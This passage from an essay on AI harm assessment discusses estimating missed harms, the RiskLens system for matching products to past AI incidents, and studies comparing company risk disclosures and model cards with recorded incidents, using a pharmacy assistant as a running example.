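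The pharmacy can also estimate how many harms it has missed by having two groups list harms separately, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose the pharmacists list 30 harms and the counter staff list 24, with 12 on both lists. The pharmacists found half of the staff's harms. If they also found about half of all harms, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 42, so about 18 have been missed. The real number is probably higher, because both groups will think of the obvious harms and overlook the same obscure ones.

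### Matching a product to past incidents

Instead of imagining harms, a team can find out what has already gone wrong with similar products. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that does the matching, using 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the type of user. RiskLens then scores how relevant each incident is to a product:

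score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar their descriptions are. The weights β set how much each match counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared technology counts most, with a weight of 1.18, and a shared way of interacting with users counts least among the eight features, at 0.49.

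For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler system, which compared only the descriptions, suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous challenge to a user. The phishing incident is more useful to a team that makes email software.

Tang and colleagues made 246 comparisons of this kind, and GPT-4o chose the RiskLens suggestion in 212 of them (86.2%). But RiskLens had learned its weights from GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so GPT-4o was judging a system trained to match its own ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which makes the result more credible as a measure of relevance.

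The win rate doesn't measure prediction, because it would be the same if none of the products had ever harmed anyone. The researchers also tried RiskLens on 150 products from the twenty months after its training data ended, and GPT-4o chose its suggestions for 128 of them. This shows that the matching still works on newer products, but not that those products went on to cause the harms in the suggested incidents.

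In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI wrote a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities the researchers asked about. But there was no comparison group, and no one else rated the plans, so participants might have rated their revisions just as highly after two hours of using a search engine instead. One participant said that the incident reports made a judgement "feel more defensible", which is useful in a meeting if the judgement is also right.

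### Has anyone compared the lists with what happened later?

No published study appears to have collected the harm models that teams wrote before launch and checked them against what their features later did. Such a study would be difficult, partly because it is hard to tell when a harm model has worked. If the pharmacy lists the double dose and corrects the record, no child falls ill. A researcher would later find a listed harm that never occurred, and couldn't easily tell whether the team had prevented it or it wouldn't have happened anyway. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) makes the related point that impact assessments deal with long, complex processes, for which it is hard to produce evidence of cause and effect.

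The closest evidence comes from a study of whole companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined the documents in which companies must tell American investors about important risks. They found 1,901 AI incidents for which a company involved had filed such documents both before and after the incident. They then sorted the risks and incidents into the same 24 types, and checked whether the company had mentioned the incident's type beforehand.

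Companies had mentioned the relevant type of incident in advance for 45% of the incidents. For half, they mentioned it neither beforehand nor in their next filing. They had mentioned the type in advance for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation or lost income for news websites.

Companies write these documents for investors and have no reason to include a harm that costs them nothing, even if a product team has written ten pages about it. The result therefore doesn't show that companies failed to foresee half of their incidents. The matching was also loose, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. By that standard, a pharmacy that wrote "the assistant may be inaccurate" would get credit for predicting the child's double dose.

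A company can also improve its score just by mentioning more types of risk. The share of incidents whose type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies wrote much more about AI. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm, or their lawyers may have listed as many risks as possible. A fair test would have to count the listed risks that never led to an incident as well as the incidents whose type nobody listed.

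Rao and colleagues made another indirect comparison, between the risks in model cards and the harms in the AI Incident Database. The table shows what share of each source falls under each of four types of risk.

| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | under 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
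| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers seem to neglect malicious use, which fits the way the photo tool on X went wrong. But most of the models are language models, while many of the malicious incidents involve fake images and videos. The developer of a general model also can't know every product that will use it. So the comparison suggests which questions developers tend to skip, but it doesn't show that any particular team missed a harm it could have foreseen.

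### Correcting the list after launch

Teams can find harms in incident databases that they would never have imagined. Allmendinger and colleagues collected incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, whose editors select the cases, and from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports automatically. After removing duplicates and reports without actual harm, they had 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

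All three databases depend heavily on news coverage, which favours large companies and English-speaking countries. A chatbot that tells a student to die makes the news, but a parent who gives too much fever syrup usually doesn't, and may never find out that the dose was wrong. Some harms are also too gradual to report as events. Allaham and colleagues note that alienation and people's loss of control over their lives, which appear in academic lists, were missing from the news articles they studied.

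This may partly explain why over-reliance makes up only 2% of the recorded incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison. When someone follows a wrong answer, there is often no wrongdoer and no public evidence. The low share is therefore no reason for a pharmacy to move over-reliance down its list. Neither the databases nor the count of invented legal citations can provide a rate.

Companies seldom revise what they tell investors, even after an incident. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, companies that had not previously mentioned the relevant type of risk added it by the next filing in only 9% of cases. When companies had already mentioned it, the wording usually stayed the same or changed without adding anything about that risk. Product teams may update their private lists more carefully, but there is no public evidence either way.

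Some companies did change their products after an incident. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

The pharmacy needs its own incident log, because its most important mistakes will probably never reach a newspaper. The log should include near misses, such as a wrong dose that a parent noticed in time. For each case, someone checks whether the harm model already had an entry that named the person and the injury. Suppose staff record 50 cases in a year, and the harm model already had entries for 35 of them. For those 35, the team has to find out why it didn't stop a harm it had foreseen. For the other 15, it can work out which question would have revealed the harm and ask it about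 the next feature.

A log contains only what someone noticed and reported. To find the rest, the pharmacy could call a random sample of parents who had asked about a dose and find out how much they gave and what the label on the bottle said. If several read out a strength that the assistant doesn't have on record, the pharmacy has found an out-of-date entry that nobody had reported.
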